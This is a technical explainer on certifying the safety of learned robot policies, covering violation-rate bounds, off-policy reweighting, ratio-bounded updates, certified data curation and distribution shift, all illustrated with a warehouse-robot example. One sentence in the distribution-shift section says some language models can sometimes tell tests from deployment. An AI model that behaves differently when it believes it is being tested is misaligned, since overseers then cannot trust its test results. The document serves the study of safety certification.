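Some of the conditions under which the collisions were recorded also end with training. If a supervisor stopped nine out of ten collisions before they happened, the robot would have had 1,000 collisions without the supervisor instead of the 100 recorded. Engineers may also have reset the robot to an empty aisle before each run, whereas in deployment it starts wherever the last run ended. Exploration can distort the count in either direction. Random actions cause some collisions that the final policy would avoid, but in the Pong experiment of Saunders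 and colleagues, the deterministic policy attempted more catastrophes than the stochastic one while learning continued.

### Safe on average, without a safe policy

Some algorithms produce a safe average by alternating between safe and unsafe policies. This can happen when an algorithm adjusts the weight on cost during training. Suppose a robot has a cost budget of 1 per run. If the weight is too low, the robot rushes and its cost is 2. The algorithm then raises the weight until the robot becomes so cautious that its cost is 0, and then lowers the weight again. The average cost is within the budget, but half of the policies have twice the allowed cost, and training may stop at one of them.

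Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, call it error cancellation when strict safety in one round makes up for a violation in another. Until their work, all known performance guarantees for this family of algorithms allowed such cancellation. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out that an algorithm can oscillate around an optimal safe policy without giving a direct way to extract one.

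Damping the oscillation can give a guarantee for the last policy. Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, reward randomness in the policy and shrink the cost weight slightly at each update. In a small synthetic problem, this kept the last policy stable, while the undamped version oscillated more. Their guarantee also requires far fewer episodes than the earlier one by Müller and colleagues. In the comparable setting, halving the permitted error multiplies the required number of episodes by about 64, rather than about 16,000.

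The guarantee assumes that some policy meets every constraint with some margin, and that the algorithm can estimate and represent values and policies accurately enough. It also applies to the expected cost rather than the violation probability.

### When a clean final stretch counts as a test

The last 2,000 violation-free runs would support an upper limit of 0.15% on the violation rate at 95% confidence if they met the conditions of a held-out test. In particular, engineers would have to freeze the policy before the first of these runs and let the robot choose actions exactly as it will in deployment, with nobody intervening.

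If the robot kept learning after every run, the 0.15% limit applies only to the average violation rate of 2,000 different policies. Each policy ran once, and one clean run supports an upper limit of only 95% on that policy's violation rate. The policy produced by the final update never ran, so the counts provide no limit for it.

Stopping training as soon as the robot completes 2,000 clean runs in a row amounts to repeating a test until it passes. Even a fixed policy with a violation probability of 0.15% per run would achieve such a streak after about 12,700 runs on average.

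In *SafeOR-Gym*, Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025) trained eight safe-learning algorithms in simulated planning environments, such as scheduling power plants and managing stock. They compared each algorithm's average cost per episode in the last training epoch with its average over ten separate evaluation episodes. In nine of the eleven environments, the two averages differed by more than 100 units and more than 30% for at least one algorithm.

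Some of these gaps favoured the final policy. In the stock problem, the P3O algorithm had an evaluation cost of zero, so its cost at the end of training must have been above 100. Ramanujam and colleagues suggest that P3O's penalty may adapt too slowly or erratically. For algorithms with a replay buffer, they suspect that the stored data no longer match the current policy. Their ten evaluation episodes are enough to reveal large gaps in average cost, especially because most of the environments are deterministic. But even ten episodes without a violation would only support an upper limit of 26% on the violation probability.

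### Reweighting the log

If the log records how likely each action was when the robot took it, engineers can try to estimate the final policy's violation probability without running it. This is called off-policy evaluation.

The probability of an episode is a product. It contains the probability of the starting state and, for each step, the probability that the policy chooses the action and the probability that the environment responds as it did. Two policies in the same environment differ only in the action probabilities. If μ is the old policy and π the new one, an episode of T steps is therefore

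w = [π(a₁|s₁) / μ(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π(a_T|s_T) / μ(a_T|s_T)]

times as likely under π as under μ. The new policy's violation probability equals the average of w over the old policy's episodes, counting w as zero for episodes without a violation. The engineers do not need to know how the environment works.

Suppose the old policy holds speed at the blind corner in 10% of runs and 2% of those runs end in a collision. In 10,000 runs, there are about 20 collisions. If the new policy holds speed in 20% of runs and is otherwise identical, each collision has a weight of 20%/10%, or 2. The estimated collision rate for the new policy is 20 × 2/10,000, or 0.4%, which matches the true rate of 2% of 20%.

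Reweighting the old policy's logged runs to estimate the new policy's risk works only if the old policy had some chance of taking every action that the new one might take. This is called the coverage condition. Suppose the old policy always braked at the corner and the new one always holds speed. Every logged run then has a weight of 0, so the estimated violation probability is 0, although the true one is 2%. A better formula would not help, because the robot never went round the corner at speed, and the log would look the same if someone stood behind it in half of all runs. To estimate the risk, engineers need a further assumption, such as that this corner is like others where the robot did hold its speed.

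Learned avoidance makes this problem worse because a careful agent stops taking the actions whose risk is in question. Even if the agent still takes them occasionally, there may be too few examples to reveal the risk. If the old policy held speed in 0.1% of runs, 10,000 runs would contain about ten examples. With a 2% chance of collision in each, there is an 82% chance that ten such runs include no collision.

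Counting weighted clean runs instead of weighted violations makes the estimate err on the side of caution. When the old policy always braked, the weighted share of clean runs is also 0, so the upper limit on the new policy's violation probability is 100%, which is valid but useless. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (2025) similarly trains policies that may use new actions, but requires a high-confidence lower bound on their performance to stay above a chosen threshold.

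### Why long episodes defeat the weights

The weight is a product over all steps, so small differences between the policies compound. Suppose the old policy chooses between two speeds with equal probability at each step, and the new one chooses them with probabilities of 60% and 40%. The average squared ratio for one step is 0.5 × (1.2² + 0.8²) = 1.04. Over a delivery run of 200 steps, the average squared weight is 1.04²⁰⁰, or about 2,550. By a common rule of thumb, dividing the number of logged runs by this figure gives the equivalent number of direct test runs. The 10,000 logged runs are then equivalent to about four direct test runs. With 20 steps per run, they would be equivalent to about 4,560.

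If the new policy always picks the same speed, the average squared ratio is 2 and the average squared weight doubles with every step. A logged run of 20 steps has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching the new policy at every step. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the number of episodes needed can grow as 2^H for H steps, even with a popular variant that accepts some bias to reduce variance.

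Other estimators replace the long product with the ratio of how often the two policies reach each state and action at a given step. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) shows that this can reduce the growth of the variance from exponential to quadratic in T. But it can also increase the variance. In one of the paper's two-step examples, the variance was 0.23 with the product and 0.32 with the ratio, even though the frequencies were known exactly. In practice, engineers would have to estimate them.

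### How far a certified policy can change

The weights also lead to a guarantee that needs no data from the new policy. Suppose the new policy never gives any action more than r times its old probability. Every factor in w is then at most r, so w is at most r^T, and

new violation probability ≤ r^T × old violation probability.

The table shows the resulting limit for an old policy whose violation probability is at most 0.1%.

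| Steps per episode | r = 1.01 | r = 1.05 | r = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11% | 0.16% | 0.93% |
| 100 | 0.27% | 13% | no useful limit |
| 200 | 0.73% | no useful limit | no useful limit |

A ratio of 1.01 allows very little change. If the old policy brakes with 90% probability and holds speed with 10%, the new one must hold speed with a probability between 9.1% and 10.1%. An action with zero probability under the old policy must also have zero probability under the new one, so the coverage condition is satisfied automatically.

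The limit can be exact. If a collision happens only when the robot holds its speed for 100 steps in a row, raising the chance of this action by 1% at each step multiplies the risk by 2.7. Most dangers depend on fewer decisions. If the two policies differ only at one blind corner, which each run passes once, only one factor of w differs from 1. Doubling the robot's chance of holding speed there would then at most double its violation probability.

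The inequality holds for every policy within the permitted ratio at once. Engineers can therefore train thousands of these policies and pick any one without dividing δ among them, because the only statistical uncertainty is in the old policy's certificate.

### SPoRt

Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, build a training method on this inequality. They start with a safe but slow base policy and run it for N episodes to obtain a limit ε_base on its violation probability. They derive this limit from scenario theory, a branch of optimisation under uncertainty, but the formula is the same as Clopper and Pearson's. The limit for a faster task policy is then

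ε_task = ε_base × αᵀ,

where α is the largest permitted ratio, called r above. At each step, a small optimisation problem replaces the action distribution the task policy proposes with the closest one that respects the ratio. The robot only ever acts on the corrected distribution, so the limit also holds during training.

In Cloete and colleagues' simulated test, a robot had to reach a goal within a time limit without entering a circular hazard, and failing to arrive in time also counted as a violation. They made the episodes as short as they could because the episode length T is an exponent. They let the robot make decisions a tenth as often as usual, and after training the base policy they cut the maximum length from 100 steps to 21. About 10,000 episodes of the base policy gave ε_base = 0.9%, with an allowed error chance of one in ten million.

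At α = 1.12, the guaranteed limit was already 10%, but the average successful episode was only 2.1% shorter. The limit reached 100% at about α = 1.25. With 100 steps instead of 21, α = 1.12 would have multiplied ε_base by more than 80,000.

The robot was much safer than these limits suggest. The corrected policies were tested for 1,000 episodes at each value of α, and the tests supported a limit of about 2.5% for values up to 1.25. Much of that 2.5% is due to the smaller number of episodes, since the base policy's limit was also about 2.5% after 1,000 episodes but fell to 0.9% after 10,000.

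The task policy's training made a large difference at higher ratios. One task policy had learned to drive straight at the goal and ignore the hazard. At α = 100, the correction no longer kept it safe, and its average path crossed the hazard. Another, trained with the correction in place, still had a test limit of about 2.5% at α = 100, and its successful episodes were 14% shorter than the base policy's. The inequality gives no useful limit for either policy at α = 100, so only the test episodes could distinguish them.

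The ratio bound has the advantage of being available before the new policy runs. It may be useful for a small update to a robot that makes few decisions per task. For larger changes, engineers need to test the new policy.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a safe policy to choose the permitted ratio, instead of assuming the worst case. The method reweights the safe policy's recorded losses and starts with a very small permitted ratio. It raises the ratio only while the estimated risk, plus a safety margin, stays within the user's tolerance. The guarantee limits the expected loss and assumes that the environment does not change. The paper applies the method to tasks such as designing biological molecules, where an action is a whole proposed sequence. Moderate risk limits improved the results in the molecule task because the system wasted fewer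 evaluations on infeasible designs.

### Testing whatever training produced

Reweighting can also underestimate the violation probability when the new policy learned from the same log. Suppose training gives zero probability to every action that came just before a recorded collision. Each recorded collision then has a weight of zero, so the estimated violation probability is zero, even if the robot still hits people in slightly different situations. Prinster and colleagues warn of a similar bias from estimating the risk of many candidates and picking the most ambitious one that looks safe.

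Fresh episodes avoid this bias. To prove that their validation step is sound, Lu and Yi treat the training data as fixed, which also fixes the candidate policy. The fresh episodes are then independent trials with the same unknown violation probability, no matter how complicated the training was.

One example is a small synthetic problem with a permitted violation probability of 13%. Training took 168 million episodes and produced 250,000 successive policies. The algorithm then drew one of these policies at random, number 59,611. In 602,267 fresh episodes, this policy had a violation rate of 12.617%. Adding a margin of 0.175 percentage points gave 12.792%, which is below the permitted 13%, so the algorithm accepted the policy. Its true violation probability, which could be calculated in this simple environment, was 12.601%.

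Lu and Yi drew the policy at random because the theorem about the quality of training concerns the average over all the policies, like the 1.27% bound for the warehouse log. The safety guarantee does not depend on the random draw, so they could have validated the last policy instead. That policy earned more reward and, with a true violation probability of 12.769%, would probably have passed the same test. Validation needed less than 0.4% as many episodes as training, but the share would be much larger for a robot that learns from a few thousand runs.

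If engineers cannot run fresh episodes, they can choose and check a policy on the same data, but they have to correct for the choice. *SNPL* (2025) adds random noise when it narrows the candidates, which limits how closely the selection can follow chance patterns in the data. It then calculates corrected bounds for the remaining policies and keeps the existing policy if none passes. Its safety theorem is asymptotic, so it holds only approximately with finite data. The coverage condition still applies, because noise and corrections cannot reveal the risk of an action that nobody has tried. Even *Certified Safety Curation* (2026), which certifies the training data before any policy exists, has to run the finished policy to bound its violation probability.

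## Certifying the training data instead of the policy

If test runs are expensive or dangerous, engineers can instead certify the recordings a policy learns from. Suppose the warehouse has recordings of 10,000 delivery runs by drivers of varying care, and its engineers want to train a robot to imitate the safe ones, a method called behaviour cloning. Checking every run would take too long.

*Certified Safety Curation*, by Adam Haroon and Cody Fleming, needs only two simple kinds of human judgement. People say which of two short clips looks safer, and they check whether each of 200 randomly drawn runs exceeded its cost budget. The method then selects runs for training and, if it can, certifies a limit on the share of them that are unsafe. This limit does not cover the policy trained on those runs.

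### Scoring runs and choosing a threshold

The clip comparisons are used to train a neural network that gives every state a safety score. Training adjusts the network so that the scores in the safer clip add up to a higher total. Because training compares only these totals, the score of a single state can be far off, but many of these errors cancel when the method averages the scores over a whole run. Haroon and Fleming used 1,000 pairs of 30-step clips per task. They labelled the safer clip in each pair with the benchmark's cost function instead of asking people.

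The engineers must then decide how high a run has to score to be selected. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) gives a procedure for such choices. The engineers list the candidate thresholds in advance, from the top 15% of runs to the top 70%. Starting with the strictest, they test whether the labelled runs above the threshold rule out an unsafe share of more than 25%. They stop at the first failure and keep the last threshold that passed.

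The strictest threshold selects 1,500 of the 10,000 runs, including about 30 of the 200 labelled runs. If 25% of the selected runs were unsafe, the chance of finding at most four unsafe runs among the 30 would be about 9.8%, and the chance of finding at most five would be 20.3%, by the binomial formula behind the Clopper-Pearson limit. With δ = 0.1, the threshold therefore passes only if at most four of the 30 are unsafe. Haroon and Fleming's exact version also accounts for the labelled runs coming from a finite collection.

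The engineers do not need to divide δ by the number of thresholds, 12, because the procedure tests them in a fixed order and stops at the first failure. To issue a false certificate, it must pass the first threshold in that order with an unsafe share above 25%, and the chance of that is at most δ. Dividing δ by 12 would allow only one unsafe run among the 30. In PointGoal1, a simulated navigation task, the fixed order produced a certificate for 65% of random label samples, compared with 30% when δ was divided.

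If even the strictest threshold fails, the procedure issues no certificate, which Haroon and Fleming call a refusal. It still returns a selection marked as uncertified. The size of this selection is a cautious estimate of how many runs in the collection are safe.

### Twelve safe policies and four certificates

Haroon and Fleming tested the method on 15 simulated tasks, in which robots had to move under a speed limit or navigate around hazards. They called a policy safe if its average cost was within the budget. Policies cloned from the selected recordings were safe on 12 tasks, compared with two for policies cloned from all the recordings.

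The procedure issued certificates on four of the 15 tasks: HalfCheetah, Walker2d, CarGoal1 and PointGoal1. All four certified policies were safe, but on Walker2d and CarGoal1 a policy cloned from all the recordings was safe too. The procedure issued none on the other 11 tasks, although eight of those policies were also safe.

The procedure refuses so often partly because few labels fall above the threshold. With 30 labels, the test allows at most four unsafe runs, or 13%, well below the 25% limit. A selection with a true unsafe share of 15% would pass only about half the time, and one with 20% about a quarter of the time. Even if all 30 runs were safe, the lowest limit the test could certify would be 7.4%, which helps explain why the procedure never certified a limit of 5%.

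More labels help if some threshold brings the unsafe share of the selected data below 25%. Otherwise, the chance of a certificate stays at or below δ however many labels the engineers collect. Haroon and Fleming estimate that an even chance of a certificate takes about 140 labels on PointGoal1, about 500 on HalfCheetah, and more than 1,000 on CarGoal2, another navigation task.

The labels are also stricter than the definition of a safe policy. With a budget of 25, a run with a cost of 26 is labeled unsafe, just like one with a cost of 200. Yet a policy that imitates many runs slightly over budget and others well under it can still have an average cost within the budget.

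### How most certificates can be false

The guarantee with δ = 0.1 means that at most 10% of label samples lead to a false certificate. This percentage includes the samples that lead to a refusal. Suppose the cleanest available selection is 30% unsafe. By luck, about 3% of samples will still contain at most four unsafe runs in 30, and every certificate issued on them will be false. In general,

share of issued certificates that are false ≤ δ / chance of issuing a certificate.

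Haroon and Fleming measured these shares by drawing thousands of fresh label samples for each task.

| Task | Samples that led to a certificate | Samples that led to a false one | False share of certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 65% | 4.3% | 7% |
| HalfCheetah | 24% | 4.7% | 20% |
| PointGoal2 | 5% | 4.7% | 100% |
| Ant | 0.4% | 0.4% | 100% |

A certificate is therefore more trustworthy if the procedure would usually certify data of this kind. Engineers can estimate how often it would from the labels they already have, and use that estimate to limit the share of certificates that are false. In the experiments, this limit held wherever at least a tenth of samples led to a certificate. It sometimes failed where certificates were rarer, because the estimated chance of certification was three to thirteen times too high.

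Certificates based on test episodes have the same weakness, as with the 100 saved policies that were all just above the limit.

### Why the method keeps whole runs

Biased replay changes the weight of individual transitions. Engineers could similarly give more weight to transitions that look safe when cloning, but Haroon and Fleming prove that this can fail even if the engineers know exactly which actions are safe.

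In the example, a robot in a corridor chooses between a safe and a risky action at every step, and a single risky action exceeds the budget. Suppose a run has 200 steps. A careful driver, who always acts safely, made 20% of the recordings. The other drivers chose at random, taking the safe action 70% of the time, so 76% of the recorded actions are safe.

The clone sees only its position in the corridor, which is the same whichever driver it is imitating. It therefore takes the safe action with a probability of 76% at each step and has almost no chance of completing a safe run. If safe transitions count 20 times as much as risky ones, the probability rises to

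(0.76 × 20) / (0.76 × 20 + 0.24) = 98.4%,

but the chance of 200 safe actions in a row is still only about 4%. To raise it to 95%, safe transitions would have to count about 1,230 times as much, and this factor grows in proportion to the length of the run. Selecting the careful driver's runs solves the problem at once, because every action in them is safe.

Haroon and Fleming also reweighted transitions using exact costs instead of the learned scores. The resulting policies had average costs of 235 on HalfCheetah and 169 on Ant, against a budget of 20. The same reweighting with the learned scores kept both costs near zero. The learned scores fall in the states leading up to a violation, whereas the exact cost of a step marks only the violation itself. This difference cannot fully explain the results, because exact values that included future costs did no better.

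Reweighting can work in some tasks. On PointGoal1, strong weights reduced the cost to 16.4, within the budget of 25, and the policy earned more reward than one cloned from selected whole runs. On CarGoal2 and PointGoal2, none of the settings that Haroon and Fleming tried was safe. Unlike in the corridor, a real robot's position and speed partly reflect its earlier actions, which may help a clone stay careful in a run that began carefully.

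Selecting short safe segments also worked badly. Even with correct labels for every segment, the clones were safe on only two of the 15 tasks.

### Safe recordings, unsafe policies

Selecting whole runs does not guarantee a safe policy either. On Swimmer, 14.5% of the selected runs were unsafe, well within the 25% limit, although the procedure had not certified this selection. The policy cloned from these runs still had an average cost of 58.9, almost three times the budget of 20. A larger selection based on the same scores gave a cost of 14.6, and Haroon and Fleming conclude that the smaller selection lacked data the clone needed. Costs on Swimmer varied widely between training runs, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

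Policies can exceed the cost budget even when every unsafe run is removed from their training data. Haroon and Fleming also cloned only recordings that were within budget, on these 15 tasks and five others. The resulting policies exceeded the budget on three of the 20 tasks, with a cost of 36.8 against a budget of 20 on Swimmer, and costs of 32.9 and 44.2 against a budget of 25 on two navigation tasks.

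In *ActSafeGuard*, Ma, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap with a simulated two-armed robot. They collected 300 successful demonstrations for each of four tasks, such as hanging up a mug. They set position limits for each arm joint from the lowest and highest values in these demonstrations, so all the training data were within the limits. They then trained two large robot-control models, π0.5 and Fast-WAM, on the data. In tests under similar conditions, π0.5 kept only 51% of its steps within the limits, and Fast-WAM only 23%.

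These percentages count a step as unsafe if any of 12 joints is outside its limits, however slightly. If each joint independently stayed within its limits 95% of the time, only 54% of steps would count as safe. The models often completed their tasks anyway. Fast-WAM, for example, placed a shoe successfully in 93% of its attempts, with only 6% of its steps inside the limits. The results show that safe demonstrations did not teach the models the limits, but they don't measure how often the robot would have caused damage.

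In *ManiGuard*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested safety rules about physical accidents, such as spilling or tipping something over. They trained robot-control models on 8,000 simulated demonstrations, all of which an automatic monitor had judged safe. The models still broke a rule in 21–42% of the test runs in which they touched a task object, and more demonstrations of the same kind did not eliminate these violations. Training on safe data did reduce them, however, and for π0.5 the violation rate fell from 54% to 21%.

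### How imitation introduces violations

The simplest cause is fitting error, meaning the network does not reproduce the recorded actions exactly. Models such as π0.5 generate actions from random noise in several steps, and Ma and colleagues name errors in this sampling as another cause.

Small errors matter most when the demonstrations are close to a limit. In Ma and colleagues' tasks, several joints have a limit of zero, probably because they rest there, so a tiny error in the wrong direction violates it. Similarly, if the recorded runs have an average cost of 19 and the budget is 20, a clone whose average cost is 10% higher will exceed the budget. Selecting runs by score can leave more room than selecting them by a yes-or-no label, because the score also distinguishes runs far below the budget from those just inside it.

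Errors can also build up over a run. If the warehouse robot makes a mistake in one of every 1,000 steps in familiar states, the chance of at least one mistake over 200 steps is 18%. The mistake may bring the robot closer to a person than any of the careful drivers came, so the recordings contain no example of how to recover. Its next action is then more likely to be wrong too, a problem researchers call compounding error.

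A standard bound shows how hard it is to rule out. If e is the average difference between the clone's action probabilities and those in the data, T the number of steps and c the highest cost per step, then

clone's expected cost ≤ expected cost of the recorded behaviour + 2T²ce.

One factor of T appears because the clone can make a mistake at any step, and the other because a mistake can raise the cost of all later steps. With 1,000 steps and a cost of at most 1 per step, e must be at most five in a million to guarantee that cloning adds no more than 10 to the total cost. Haroon and Fleming consider the bound far too loose to certify a policy in practice.

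The worst case is more severe for continuous actions, such as steering angles. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) construct control problems in which the imitator's error during execution, relative to its error on the expert's data, grows exponentially with the number of steps. This happens even though the system is stable and the expert's behaviour is smooth. The result applies to smooth, deterministic imitators, whatever algorithm trained them.

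Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary cloning avoids this problem and works well if the expert's data are sufficiently spread out. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) also studies more varied demonstrations, along with policies that commit to several actions at a time. Selecting only the safest runs could reduce this variety if it removes the examples of recovery.

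Engineers can also correct actions during training. In *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, Cao and Borrelli (2026) repeatedly adjusted a network in a simulated car race towards actions that a safety model allowed, which reduced the share of episodes with a violation from 15% to 1%. Ma and colleagues instead built the joint limits into the model so that it shortens any movement that would cross one, and all steps stayed within the limits. Both methods require an explicit description of what is safe, which recordings alone do not provide.

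### Bounds on the finished policies

Haroon and Fleming therefore also tested the finished policies. They pooled 100 episodes from each of five training runs on each of the 15 tasks and calculated Clopper-Pearson limits at 90% confidence. The upper limit on the chance that an episode exceeds its budget was 22.4% for policies trained on their selections, 62.7% for policies trained on all the recordings, and 24.3% for policies trained only on safe recordings. These limits describe a policy picked at random from all the tasks and training runs. On PointGoal2, the average cost was within budget, but the upper limit on the chance that an episode exceeds it was 31.8%.

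With 2,000 new episodes per policy, engineers could certify that the expected cost was within budget for all five training runs on ten of the 15 tasks. On PointCircle1, where the budget was 25, three policies had average costs between 4.7 and 7.3, while the other two had average costs of 27.6 and 59.1. Neither the size of a selection nor the share of it that was unsafe predicted such failures well, so engineers had to run the policies to find them.

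Haroon and Fleming agree that a certificate for the policy is the stronger statement about that policy. They argue for certifying the data first because it requires no new runs, can be done before any policy exists, and produces a selection that other learning methods can reuse.

They tested this reuse with the Constrained Decision Transformer, a method that normally learns from recordings with a cost for every step and lets the user request a target cost. When it was trained on all the recordings, its costs were about 37 on CarGoal1 and PointGoal1, above the budget of 25, and requesting a much lower cost did not make it safe. Training it on the certified selections instead reduced the costs to 6.8 and 5.4, but reduced its reward by about 70%. All 36 of its runs on certified selections from the four tasks were within budget.

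But the same data made another method less safe. Contrastive preference learning trains a policy directly from comparisons between clips. On Walker2d, where the cost budget was 20, its average cost was 17 when trained on all the recordings and 51 when trained on the certified selection. Haroon and Fleming suggest that the selection, about a fifth the size of the full collection, was too small for a weaker learner.

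## What happens to a certificate when deployment differs from testing

A test of the finished policy supports a limit only for runs like those in the test. Suppose the warehouse robot has completed 3,000 clean test runs, which limits its violation probability to 0.1% at 95% confidence. The warehouse then hires temporary staff, so more of the robot's runs pass through crowded aisles. This difference between test and deployment conditions is called a distribution shift. Whether the 0.1% limit still holds depends on what changed.

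### What can change

| What changes | Example | Can engineers reuse the old test runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting conditions | More runs begin with a full load | Yes, with new weights, if some test runs began that way |
| Mix of tasks | More deliveries go through crowded aisles | Yes, with new weights, if some test runs did too |
| Dynamics | Worn brakes lengthen the stopping distance | No |
| Other people's reactions | Workers get used to the robot and stop stepping aside | No |
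| Sensors | Dust covers the camera | No |
| Definition of a violation | Near misses now count | Yes, if the recordings show near misses |

Starting conditions and the mix of tasks determine which situations the robot meets, so importance weights can correct for changes in them. Worn brakes change what happens in a given situation, and reweighting the old runs cannot reveal that change. If testers had varied and recorded brake wear, they could treat it as another starting condition and reweight for it too.

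If the bumper sensor starts to miss contacts, the recorded violation rate falls even though the robot is no safer. The definition of a violation can also change the rate greatly. *BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) tested robot models that pick up groceries in simulation. With a contact force limit of 50 newtons for every task, the violation rate was 45%. But expert demonstrations exceeded 50 newtons in 92% of the tasks with butter. Setting a separate limit for each task from expert demonstrations reduced the rate to 8.6%.

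### What testing cannot rule out

Suppose a share q of deployment runs takes place in conditions that no test run included, and the rest follow the test distribution. The test results would look the same if every run in the new conditions were safe and if every one ended in a collision. Without a further assumption, the best available limit is therefore

violation probability in deployment ≤ (1 − q) · ε + q.

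With ε = 0.1% and q = 2%, the limit is about 2.1%, or 21 times the certified limit. More testing in the old conditions hardly helps, since three million clean runs would only lower the limit to 2.0001%. If a system can tell tests from deployment, as some language models sometimes can, q may be as large as 1.

An assumption about the new conditions can bring the limit down again. If those conditions are at most ten times as dangerous as the old limit allows, the limit becomes 0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 1%, or about 0.12%. The test runs provide no evidence for the factor of ten, so engineers would have to justify it another way, for example from the robot's stopping distance.

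Engineers can estimate q from ordinary deployment runs, without waiting for violations. If 3,000 randomly chosen deployment runs contain no new conditions, q is at most 0.1% at 95% confidence. Adding this to the original certificate's bound limits the violation rate in deployment to about 0.2%. The confidence drops to 90% because either bound could be wrong. This method works only if engineers can recognise new conditions when they occur.

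### Carrying a limit over to new conditions

Two simple bounds apply when engineers can say how far deployment differs from testing. Let P(V) be the probability of a violation in a test run and Q(V) the probability in a deployment run.

The total variation distance d is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. A violation is one such event, so

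Q(V) ≤ P(V) + d ≤ ε + d.

The other bound uses a likelihood ratio. If no kind of run is more than B times as likely in deployment as in testing, adding up the probabilities of all the runs that contain a violation gives

Q(V) ≤ B · P(V) ≤ B · ε.

Suppose 20% of test runs passed through crowded aisles, 40% of deployment runs do, and nothing else has changed. Crowded runs are twice as likely in deployment as in testing, and other runs are 0.75 times as likely, so B = 2 and d = 0.2.

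Distributionally robust methods choose a measure of distance and calculate the worst result for any distribution within a stated distance of the test distribution. One common measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence D, the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio in deployment. Here it is 0.4 × ln 2 + 0.6 × ln 0.75, or 0.105. The highest violation probability x that this permits satisfies

x · ln(x/ε) + (1 − x) · ln((1 − x)/(1 − ε)) = D.

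| What engineers know about the shift | Value | Limit in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Largest likelihood ratio, B | 2 | 0.2% |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence, D | 0.105 | 3.9% |
| Total variation distance, d | 0.2 | 20.1% |

All three limits describe the same shift. The last is so high because, at a distance of 0.2, every additional crowded run could end in a collision. If instead 2% of deployment runs are in entirely new conditions, B is infinite, but d can be as low as 2%, which again gives a limit of 2.1%.

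To support B = 2, the engineers need counts of crowded runs in both periods and a reason to believe that nothing else has changed. The bound weakens as more features change. If ten independent features each have a likelihood ratio of up to 1.5, B can be as high as 1.5¹⁰, or about 58.

A small d is even harder to support. Engineers could train a classifier to tell test runs from deployment runs. If it is right 60% of the time on equal numbers of new runs from each, d is at least 0.2, apart from sampling error. If it does no better than chance, a stronger classifier might still find a difference. Such data can show that d is large, but putting an upper limit on d requires an argument about how the deployment runs arise.

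Engineers can avoid estimating the mix of conditions by certifying each condition separately. If the violation probability is at most 0.1% in crowded aisles and at most 0.1% elsewhere, it is at most 0.1% for any mixture of the two. This requires more testing. With 50 conditions and a total δ of 0.05, each condition needs about 6,900 runs without a violation, or about 345,000 in all.

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many examples are needed to certify systems that act only when a prediction looks reliable. The certificate requires at least 90% of accepted predictions to be correct. If the true error rate is 5%, an 80% chance of getting the certificate takes 179 examples for a single group, or 450 per group for 50 groups. With 50 groups and a true error rate of 9%, it takes 13,407 per group. The number of examples needed per group therefore depends much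 more on how close the true error rate is to the 10% limit than on the number of groups.

### Weighted conformal prediction

Engineers can also use weights to set a safety margin. Suppose the robot predicts where people will walk, and the engineers record its largest error in each of 99 test runs. If the next run comes from the same distribution, its largest error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. A margin equal to the fifth-largest recorded error will therefore be wide enough with at least 95% probability. This method, called conformal prediction, needs no assumption about the shape of the error distribution.

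The argument fails if crowded runs become more common, because the next run is then more likely to have a large error. Weighted conformal prediction counts each recorded run in proportion to its likelihood ratio. Suppose 20 of the 99 runs were crowded and have a weight of 2, while the other 79 have a weight of 0.75. If the next run is also crowded, the total weight is

20 × 2 + 79 × 0.75 + 2 = 101.25.

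At most 5% of the total weight, or 5.06, may lie above the margin. The next run's error is unknown, so its weight of 2 counts toward this limit, leaving 3.06. If the largest errors all came from crowded runs, only one of them may exceed the margin. The engineers must then set the margin at the second-largest error instead of the fifth-largest.

The calculation is exact only if the weights are right. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) notes that users usually have to estimate the ratios, which can weaken the guarantee, and that distributionally robust methods require an exact description of the permitted shifts. Adaptive methods, which change the margin as errors occur, can follow any shift but generally give no probability limit for the controlled system.

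### When a new policy causes the shift

Updating the policy can change how people behave. If the robot starts passing closer to people, some will step back and others will stop suddenly, so errors recorded under the old policy no longer represent errors under the new one. Prinster and colleagues' reweighting does not cover this, because it assumes the environment stays the same.

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) treats other agents' reactions to the policy as a disturbance of limited size. The planner keeps a safety distance from the other agents' predicted paths. Before each policy update, it widens this distance by the most that the update could change their reactions. It then collects data under the new policy and repeats the calculation.

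Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues apply the same idea to controllers based on an imperfect model of the system, and give an example where an ordinary conformal margin can fail badly. A system starts at a position x between 0 and 1 and must stay at or above 0. In the model, an input u changes x at a rate of u. The true rate is −(1 + x)u, so positive inputs lower x.

The old controller always uses u = −0.3, which moves x up, so every run is safe. From these runs, conformal prediction gives a margin of 1.34 for the model's error, at a 90% level over two time units. A new controller uses this margin to try to keep x away from 0. Because it relies on the model, it applies a positive input of 1.34 − 0.5x, which actually drives x below 0 in every run. The model's error in the new runs is always at least 2.5, well above the margin.

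The remedy is to allow in advance for the effect of the update. If e is the calibrated error under the current controller, the new margin must satisfy

new margin ≥ e + κ · |new margin − old margin|,

where κ limits how much the error can grow for each unit of change in the margin. With an old margin of 1, e = 1.2 and κ = 0.2, the new margin is 1.25. The controller then runs with this margin, and its new data determine the next one.

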